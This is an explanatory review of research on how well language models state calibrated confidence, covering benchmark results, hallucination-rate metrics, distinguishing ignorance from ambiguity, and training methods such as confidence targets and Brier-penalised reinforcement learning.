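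Most independent evidence on the leading commercial models concerns their stated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions about physical situations, exact calculations, the wording of famous books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the Brier score each test-taker would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

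| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

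Opus and Gemini Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini got more answers right, while Opus's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer's confidence did this best, but one person is not much evidence about people in general. Flash-Lite, a cheaper model released around the same time as Gemini Pro, would have scored much better if it had stated 55% confidence every time. The best models were somewhat underconfident on the unknowable questions. They stated about 25%, the chance of a random guess being right, but were right more often than that.

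Newer models can still be very overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six companies 41 questions that required combining facts from several financial documents, and asked each question three times. When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. On an easier chart-reading quiz, it had averaged 97.9% confidence and was right 97.1% of the time, so its confidence nearly matched its accuracy there only because the quiz was easy. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the document questions and underconfident on the quiz. The document test is small, and it probably overstates the overconfidence because its automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong.

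The largest gap was in predictions about research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, the model worked on the remaining 87 for up to three weeks, and a computer checked its proofs.

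| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of solving each problem, which implies about 54 solutions out of 87, but it found 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% every time and 0.093 for stating the actual success rate of 10.3%. The model chose the problems, so the results show that it was overconfident about those, but not how it would rate conjectures it considers unpromising. Its ranking of the problems was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

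Forecasts of outside events look better calibrated. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked seven model versions for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win in football matches. The seven models' averaged probabilities broadly matched the results, with no consistent bias, although this doesn't show that each model was calibrated. The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The result rated most likely occurred in 49.8% of the matches where a model's confidence was lowest relative to its other ratings, and in 73.1% of those where it was highest. These ratings helped identify the better forecasts but were not calibrated probabilities.

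### How often models guess

A widely quoted figure for leading models is the "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. Its own test lets a model decline, and the rate is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}.$$

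The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. In its later rankings, two Google models had the lowest rate, 4%: Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, came next at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model in those rankings, answering 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting.

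The rate doesn't measure calibration error, because it is calculated without any stated probabilities. A model that answers every question, and gives 10% confidence to guesses that are right 10% of the time, could be perfectly calibrated and still have a rate of 100%. The rate also isn't the chance that a given answer is wrong, as two invented models show.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
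|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% |
| Model B | 10 | 9 | 81 | 10% | 47% |

In an earlier version of the rankings, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, with the lowest rate, 1%. The model had declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but the rate doesn't measure how many it could answer correctly.

Even an ideal model would sometimes guess wrong on this test. The overall score goes up a point for a right answer, down a point for a wrong answer and stays the same for a refusal, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 60% confident on half of 100 questions and 20% confident on the other half. If it answers only the first half, it gets 30 right and 20 wrong, for a score of 10 and a guessing rate of 29%. Declining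 every question would reduce both the guessing rate and the score to zero.

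## Do language models tell ignorance from ambiguity?

If you ask a language model many times to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, it might say "Elsa" two-thirds of the time and "Anna" the rest. If you ask it which English county Judi Dench was born in, it might say "Yorkshire" two-thirds of the time and "Lancashire" the rest. The usual measures of a model's uncertainty give the two questions the same score, even though both answers to the first are correct and only "Yorkshire" is correct for the second.

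The simplest measure is how much the answers vary when you sample several. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced one such measure, *semantic entropy*, in 2023. It groups the answers by meaning, using a second model to check whether they imply each other, and takes the entropy of the groups' probabilities. The result is zero if every answer means the same thing, and about 0.92 bits for both the Elsa/Anna answers and the Yorkshire/Lancashire answers.

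Another measure is disagreement within an ensemble, which is the entropy of the models' averaged answers minus the average of their separate entropies. If two models always say "Elsa" and a third always says "Anna", the disagreement is again 0.92 bits, even though both answers are correct.

### Why the measures work when there is one right answer

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why these measures have looked so successful. Let p\* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's distribution. They split the total uncertainty into

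$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y) \;=\; \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{known ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

If the true distribution for the princess question is two-thirds Elsa and one-third Anna, the model matches it and has no ignorance. For the Dench question, the true distribution puts all the probability on Yorkshire, so there is no known ambiguity, and the ignorance is −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits.

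When a question has one right answer, a model's ignorance is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees ignorance. For example, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.92 bits, neither answer can have a probability above two-thirds, so the ignorance must be at least 0.58 bits. Disagreement between models can't exceed the entropy of their average prediction, so strong disagreement means that entropy is high, which guarantees ignorance too.

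Low entropy doesn't guarantee knowledge, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. But a well-trained model can't do this often. Suppose a model gives its top answer at least 99% probability on 80% of questions, and its average loss over all questions is 0.4 bits. Each of these confident answers that is wrong has a loss of at least 6.6 bits, so at most 8% of them can be wrong.

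Neither guarantee holds when several answers can be right. For any distribution p over K answers, the ignorance is zero if the true distribution is also p. But the least likely answer under p has a probability of at most 1/K, so if it is the only right answer, the ignorance is at least log K. No calculation from p alone can therefore show how much of the spread is ignorance. The proof doesn't rule out methods that use more than p, such as the model's internal activity or its answers to follow-up questions.

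### Testing the measures on questions with several answers

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and an estimate of how likely each answer should be. They used two existing data sets. AmbigQA (Min et al., 2020) contains real search queries, many with more than one reading. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains 2,042 questions that are clear but have several answers, such as who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*.

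For each question, Tomov and colleagues counted how often each right answer appeared with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, and used another model to check that the text stated the relevant fact. They found 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. This produced distributions for 468 MAQA questions and 2,553 AmbigQA questions. Counts from two other large text collections were similar.

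The table shows how often each measure correctly ranked two questions by the model's ignorance, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six versions of open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions meant to have one answer each.

| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
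| Small network trained on internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The AmbigQA scores are higher mostly because one answer dominates in many of its questions. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many of the measures gave higher values when the model was less ignorant, the reverse of what they should do. Another method, designed for questions with several answers, tests how easily misleading text in the prompt sways the model. It scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA.

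The problem was worse in larger models. From the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 27-billion-parameter version, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. The small model's answers vary mainly when it doesn't know the answer, while the large model's answers may vary because it knows several right ones.

### Is it ignorance to say "Elsa" every time?

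These results depend on an unusual definition of ignorance. A model that says "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time has 1.3 bits of ignorance by this definition, more than twice as much as the model that is unsure about Dench, even though it would give a right answer every time someone asked it for one princess. Post-trained models often give the same answer in nearly every sample like this, even when several answers are right.

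Wikipedia counts may be a fair guide to what a model would learn from its training text, but they are a poor guide to what it should output. Tomov and colleagues give the example of someone asking which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Metformin's share of mentions is not the share of patients who should take it. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown models approach these frequencies, even with unlimited data.

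Goloburda and colleagues tested how well 20 methods pick out wrong answers when any valid answer counts as right, which matters more to most users. They used three open models and their 539 triplets of questions. Their score, the *prediction rejection ratio*, is 1 if discarding the most uncertain answers removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random. Each cell below gives the score for questions with one right answer, then the score for questions with several.

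| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.61, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.57, 0.54 | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| Semantic density | 0.74, 0.53 | 0.59, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49 |
| Stated confidence | 0.43, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.34 | 0.57, 0.40 |

Semantic density measures how much probability a model gives to answers close in meaning to its main one. It was the best method for Llama when a question had one right answer, but lost much of its advantage when there were several. Semantic entropy got clearly worse with several right answers in only one of the three models. Semantic entropy can therefore be useful for finding errors even when it is nearly useless for estimating a model's distance from Wikipedia's frequencies.

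No method was best for every source of uncertainty. Methods that combined token probabilities with agreement between samples did best on questions with one answer, but token probabilities alone often did as well or better on questions with several answers. On a mix of clear and unclear questions, stated confidence was the best method for Qwen and the second best for Gemma.

If you know that a question has several answers, asking for all of them avoids much of the problem. A model that can name both princesses can then answer "Elsa and Anna" every time, so variation between samples is better evidence of ignorance. Yang and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-4. On factual questions, agreement between samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.81 when there was one answer and 0.79 when there were several. For token entropy, tested on six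 open models, the AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

### Answering instead of asking

An unclear question can cause the opposite error. A model may settle on one reading and give the same answer every time, so its entropy is low even though the person may have meant something else. Llama responded to 19 of Goloburda and colleagues' 539 unclear questions with a request for clarification or a refusal to answer, Qwen to 4, and Gemma to none.

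The instructions probably contributed to this, since they told the models to give only the answer, in one sentence. The researchers say that better prompts can improve the behavior. A model that doesn't ask for clarification may also still have noticed the problem. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Su and Cardie that models often recognize an unclear question when asked directly, yet answer it anyway in ordinary use.

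Asking directly doesn't always work, however. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters whether questions were ambiguous. On two sets of text questions, the models' replies separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity may be more informative than its reply. In a study of vague medical questions, Liu and colleagues trained a simple detector on the activity of four small models at the last token of the prompt. It separated vague questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00, including on a set of exam questions it had not trained on. Semantic entropy scored 0.45 to 0.62, and asking the model scored 0.44 to 0.83.

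These results probably make the task look too easy, because the detector may have learned to recognize the style of the language model that made the questions vague. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports a harder test on AmbigQA, a set of naturally occurring questions labeled by people. One example is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could refer to an anagram or dyslexia. Detectors trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.71 to 0.73, compared with at least 0.89 for the same model on the medical questions. Measures based on sampled answers scored about 0.54.

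Staliūnaitė and colleagues then used an estimate of ambiguity to help predict errors. For example, the number of levels in Pac-Man could be 256, or 21 if you count only the levels before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor that used only semantic entropy gave the model's correct answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. Adding the ambiguity estimate lowered this to almost zero.

For Qwen3-14B, adding the estimate to semantic entropy raised the prediction rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.761 on TriviaQA. The ratio rose on TriviaQA even though its questions are supposed to have one answer, perhaps because about 16% of them are underspecified. Adding the estimate to a predictor that already combined six measures of uncertainty raised the ratio much less, from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.813 on TriviaQA.

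This improvement may not all come from recognizing ambiguity. Using the human labels on AmbigQA instead of the estimates raised the score for semantic entropy only to 0.471. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But the estimate may also reflect something else that predicts errors, such as how hard the question is.

Internal activity can also help when the model has to answer from a text. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from the same split between known ambiguity and ignorance. They estimate ignorance from internal signs of whether the model is relying on the text, understanding it, and answering honestly. Their method improved the prediction rejection ratio by up to 0.13 over earlier trained detectors. That ratio measures how well a method finds wrong answers, so the improvement doesn't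 show that the method separates ignorance from ambiguity.

### Comparing answers to clarified questions

In 2024, Bairu Hou and colleagues proposed a method that needs no access to the model's internals. A language model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the model being tested answers each version several times. If its answers differ between versions, the original question was unclear. If they differ within a version, the model doesn't know. With Y for the answer and C for the clarification, the split is

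$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C[H(Y \mid C)]}_{\text{ignorance}} + \underbrace{H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_C[H(Y \mid C)]}_{\text{unclear question}}.$$

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, give the example "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about teams or players. Suppose a model always answers "the New York Yankees" for teams and "Yogi Berra" for players. If the two readings are weighted equally, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it from the ambiguity of the question. If the model instead split its answers evenly between two teams for the first reading and two players for the second, the total would be 2 bits, 1 from ambiguity and 1 from ignorance.

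The original method treats two answers as either the same or different. Walha and colleagues instead measure how similar the answers are in meaning. They tested both methods on 200 AmbigQA questions, using GPT-4o to write the clarifications.

| AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions | Phi-4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Clarified questions, answers same or different | 0.63 | 0.60 |
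| Clarified questions, graded similarity | 0.69 | 0.60 |

On a set of artificial instructions, the graded version scored about 0.86 for both models. But it requires up to 100 answers per question, ten for each of ten clarifications. It also can't help with the princess question, which is already clear, so a model that varied between Elsa and Anna would still appear ignorant.

Chen and colleagues object that a model has to interpret a question before it can rephrase it, so it may remove the ambiguity the method is supposed to measure. They instead make small edits that require no understanding, such as replacing a word with a synonym or changing "Who's" to "Who is", and check whether the answers vary. On text questions, their method scored 0.50 to 0.65, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for semantic entropy, so it was often better but still weak. The objection seems less serious for Hou and colleagues'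 method, which deliberately generates several readings, although it will miss any reading the clarifying model doesn't generate.

Tang and colleagues point out that the model's own knowledge limits which readings it can consider. If you ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the newer film has no second answer to offer. Their method, CircleClar, works in three steps:

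1. Ask the model several times for every plausible answer.
2. For each answer, have the model write a clarified question that leads to it.
3. Ask the model each clarified question several times, and keep the answer only if the model reliably returns to it.

The number of answers left helps decide whether the model should answer, ask or abstain. CircleClar recovered the answers available to the model better than the alternatives in 7 of 12 combinations of model and data set. Larger models tended to have more of the valid answers available, but even the strongest one tested lacked many of them. This is a serious limit for users, because if nothing prompts a model to ask which film someone means, it may confidently answer "Scarlett Johansson" when they mean the 1967 film.

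### The leading models

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, and the trends among smaller models are mixed. Semantic entropy became a worse guide to ignorance on MAQA as models grew. But larger models knew more of the possible answers to ambiguous questions, which should help them notice when they need to ask. Goloburda and colleagues add that commercial systems may behave differently because they often have built-in ways to clarify a request or look things up.

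Outside researchers could test semantic entropy and the clarification methods on commercial models, since both need only the models' answers. The detectors that did best on AmbigQA need access to a model's internal activity, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

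## How can a system be built to state calibrated confidence?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published how they want their models to handle uncertainty. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should act and why, Anthropic asks for "calibrated uncertainty in claims" and says that Claude "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has." OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced that the company had reorganized its similar document, the Model Spec, around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about." An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer,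 a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Anthropic's two phrases describe different targets. A model that gives a set of answers with 95% confidence, and states that number, conveys exactly as much confidence as it has, but it is badly calibrated if only 60% of those answers are right. Most of the methods below are meant to improve calibration, and a few are meant to make the stated number match the model's internal confidence.

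### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The cheapest method leaves the model alone and adjusts its numbers, using questions with known answers that the model did not see in training. *Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017, takes the model's raw score z for each possible answer and divides it by a constant T before converting the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

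A T above 1 makes the model less confident in its most probable answer, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. The developer chooses the T that works best on the held-out questions.

One constant can't fix errors that run in opposite directions. For the 200-answer system, a T of about 1.6 correctly turns 90% into 80%, but it also turns 60% into 56% when the right figure is 65%. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It fits the curve with the lowest squared error among all curves that never go down, so it would give 80% and 65%. But it needs more data, because with only a few answers at each level it will fit the noise.

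Neither method adds much information. Kumaran and colleagues, who used temperature scaling on GPT-4o, note that it leaves the AUROC unchanged. This is exactly true when each question has two options, but with more options, two questions can occasionally switch places in the confidence ranking. Suppose the scores for three options are 1, 0 and −9 on one question and 2, 0 and 0 on another. The model's confidence in its top-scoring answer is 73% on the first and 79% on the second, but at T = 3 it is 57% and 49%. This switch is an accident of the formula and gives no reason to expect a better ranking.

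The correction also depends on the mix of questions. The corrected 200-answer system would be overconfident again if its users asked only about chemistry.

Recalibration can't distinguish ignorance from known ambiguity, because it uses only the stated probability. The woman with the tested coin and the man guessing about rivers both said 50%, so recalibration will give them both the same new probability.

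### Charging for wrong answers

Some overconfidence comes from the way people grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, checked ten popular tests and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know." On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than the zero for "I don't know." Developers who tune models to do well on these tests will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

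"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that better training text is unlikely to stop models from confidently giving false answers. By its reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing else in the data would let it work out the date. Searching the web helps, but a model that searches and finds nothing still scores better by guessing on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

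Their remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's confidence is c, its expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when c is above t, so answering is worthwhile only above the target. It is Chow's rule with the costs written into the question. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives a penalty of 3, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 as the penalty for 75%, but that would put the threshold at 67%.)

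With its confidence corrected to 80% and 65%, the 200-answer system gets 145 points under ordinary grading if it answers everything, and 80 if it answers only the questions where it is 80% confident. With a target of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering everything gets 145 − 3 × 55 = −20 points, and answering only the more confident half gets 80 − 3 × 20 = 20.

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to state the confidence target, rather than leaving this to separate tests for hallucination. A single model can then score best at every target, whereas if graders keep the penalty for wrong answers secret, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Graders can also check the model's calibration by comparing its accuracy at different targets, without asking it for a probability.

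Some models can already follow such instructions to a degree. Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold in the prompt and found that models used their confidence to decide when to abstain. But they had already excluded one model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions when given the option.

Training can make the behavior more reliable, but a fixed penalty teaches only one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods with this limitation. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the user gives, and largely preserves the model's other abilities.

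All these schemes give "I don't know" the same score, whatever the reason for it. A model that asks "Do you mean a landline or a cell phone?" gets zero, just like one that gives up. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) counts some of these cases separately, using a second model to sort replies into answers, abstentions and claims that the question lacks the information needed to answer it. This could show whether training has made a model better at one kind of caution and worse at another.

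### Putting a proper score in the reward

A more direct approach is to ask for a probability and score it. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 in 2022 to add a probability to each answer. The target was GPT-3's accuracy on groups of similar questions. The training minimized squared error, which makes it a form of Brier scoring.

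Most developers now train reasoning models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtract a Brier penalty:

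$$\text{reward} = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong one earns −0.25 at 50% and −1 at full confidence. If declining to answer earns zero, this is the same order as in OpenAI's 2025 ranking.

A model can't do well here by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, it scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model should choose the answer most likely to be right and state its confidence honestly.

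Other rewards fail this test. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest report earns −p(1 − p), so a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores as well as a right answer given with 100% confidence, and better than any answer the model is unsure of. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, had this weakness. Adding the correctness reward to a logarithmic penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the model would still earn more by being wrong on purpose when its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

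Training with the Brier penalty is like training on all of Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets at once. Suppose an examiner picks the target t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and multiplies all the points by 1 − t. The model answers whenever its confidence q is above t. On average, a right answer then earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one earns −q²/2, exactly half of what each earns under Damani and colleagues' reward.

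Damani and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the trained models on six other sets of questions, including science, trivia and school mathematics.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
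|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a second model trained to predict errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On other questions, the ECE was still high at 0.21, although the ordinary reward had made calibration worse than before training. Even on the familiar questions, much of the benefit came from calibration rather than resolution. The model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 if it had stated 62% confidence every time.

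The models also wrote a short analysis of their uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the model trained with the ordinary reward to write the same analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the Brier penalty to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

On mathematics problems, the method reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A version that first learned from 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. When a model gave several incompatible answers to an unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

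A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the same reward but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This could help locate an error, but it doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge or the evidence is ambiguous.

Damani and colleagues say in a footnote that their setup doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that its answer is correct, p, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. In their experiment, much of the uncertainty came from a missing paragraph, which one search could have supplied. A user would benefit if the model wrote "a paragraph is missing" in its analysis, but the reward would be the same if the model left it out.

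### Training text that helps a reader forecast

A single confidence number works for a one-word answer but not for a one-page biography, which may contain thirty claims. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Neil Band, Xuechen Li and colleagues (2024) score a model's text by the forecasts readers make about related questions after reading it. They call the model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts.

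Training has two stages. In the first, the model writes several passages on the same subject, and a second model combines them into one, using phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" for claims that appear in only some of the passages. The first model is then trained to write like the combined passage. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a passage, a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the answers to a question about the subject, and a proper scoring rule applied to those probabilities determines the reward. If the passage says confidently that a scientist was born in Vienna, and she was born in Graz, the reader makes a bad forecast and the model receives a low reward.

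With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this produced much better calibrated forecasts than training for factual accuracy alone, with similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, which the model had not trained on. The main weakness is that the simulated reader can interpret a word such as "possible" differently from a person, so a text that works for the simulated reader may mislead people.

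This method comes closer than the others to rewarding a description of how much is known. The reader currently makes only one forecast per question, so "50%, and a CT scan would probably settle it" scores no higher than "50%". An ordinary proper score would reward the extra information if the reader also had to make a second forecast after seeing new evidence, such as one toss of a coin. The right second forecast depends on whether the coin had already been tested, so a text that included this information would lead to better second forecasts.

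### Matching the confidence inside

The other target is for a model's words to match its internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (Gabrielle Liu, Gal Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured that confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed with each other, and compared it with how decisively the model phrased its claims. Most models did badly, and some methods designed to improve calibration made the match worse. The researchers then wrote prompts based on human metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), which improved the match by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the new answers to the originals 83% of the time.

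Researchers in 2026 have looked inside the models for the cause of the mismatch. Kumaran and colleagues decoded a model's internal activity just before it answered and found more information there than either token probability or stated confidence conveys. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) summarizes two other findings. Miao and Ungar found that two unrelated directions in a model's internal activity represent how likely it is to be right and how much confidence it will state, so one can change without the other. Zhao and colleagues identified parts of a model that raise its stated confidence when it is wrong.

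If a model contains information about whether its answers are right, training might teach it to use that information when stating its confidence. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. He had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times, then set a target confidence for each question based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all. He preregistered his plan, including a rule to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right.

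The plan failed. The AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points. The rule had removed almost all the questions with low targets, so the model learned to say 95% regardless of the question. Cacioli then dropped the rule in a second attempt, which he labels exploratory. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. But the model now said either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right 22.3% of the time when it said 5% and 77.1% of the time when it said 95%, so it was still far from calibrated. Accuracy was again more than 7 points lower.

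The targets Cacioli calls "self-consistency" depend on whether the model's answers are correct. If all ten answers to a question agree and are wrong, the model is perfectly consistent, yet its target is 5%. This dependence also explains why the ten-answer signal had an AUROC of 0.999. The second experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to report roughly which questions it tends to get right. It didn't test real consistency as the target, and there is good reason to think that would have worked less well.

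### Errors that never vary

In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most ways of measuring a language model's uncertainty are a form of clustering. For example, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, can show that a model is consistent but not that it is right. If a model gives the same wrong date for a battle every time, its semantic entropy is zero.

They also found that the measures often identify different questions as the most uncertain. On a set of science questions, they compared the 10% that each of three methods rated most uncertain. For each pair of methods, only 8% to 22% of the questions on at least one list were on both.

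Their argument is convincing for methods that compare sampled answers. They also apply it to a model's own judgment of whether its answer is true. Their evidence is that answers the model rates highly and those it rates poorly form separate groups in its internal activity. This evidence is weaker, because a model that could detect its own errors would show the same pattern.

A small study suggests that a model's stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones better than consistency across samples does. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models the same 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three more samples. The models made 17 errors between them, and in six, all the samples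 agreed on the wrong answer. With so few errors and only three extra samples, the exact figures mean little. Stated confidence also varied somewhat with the wording of the request. When the researchers reworded it, confidence in the same answer crossed an 80% threshold in 4% to 9% of cases.

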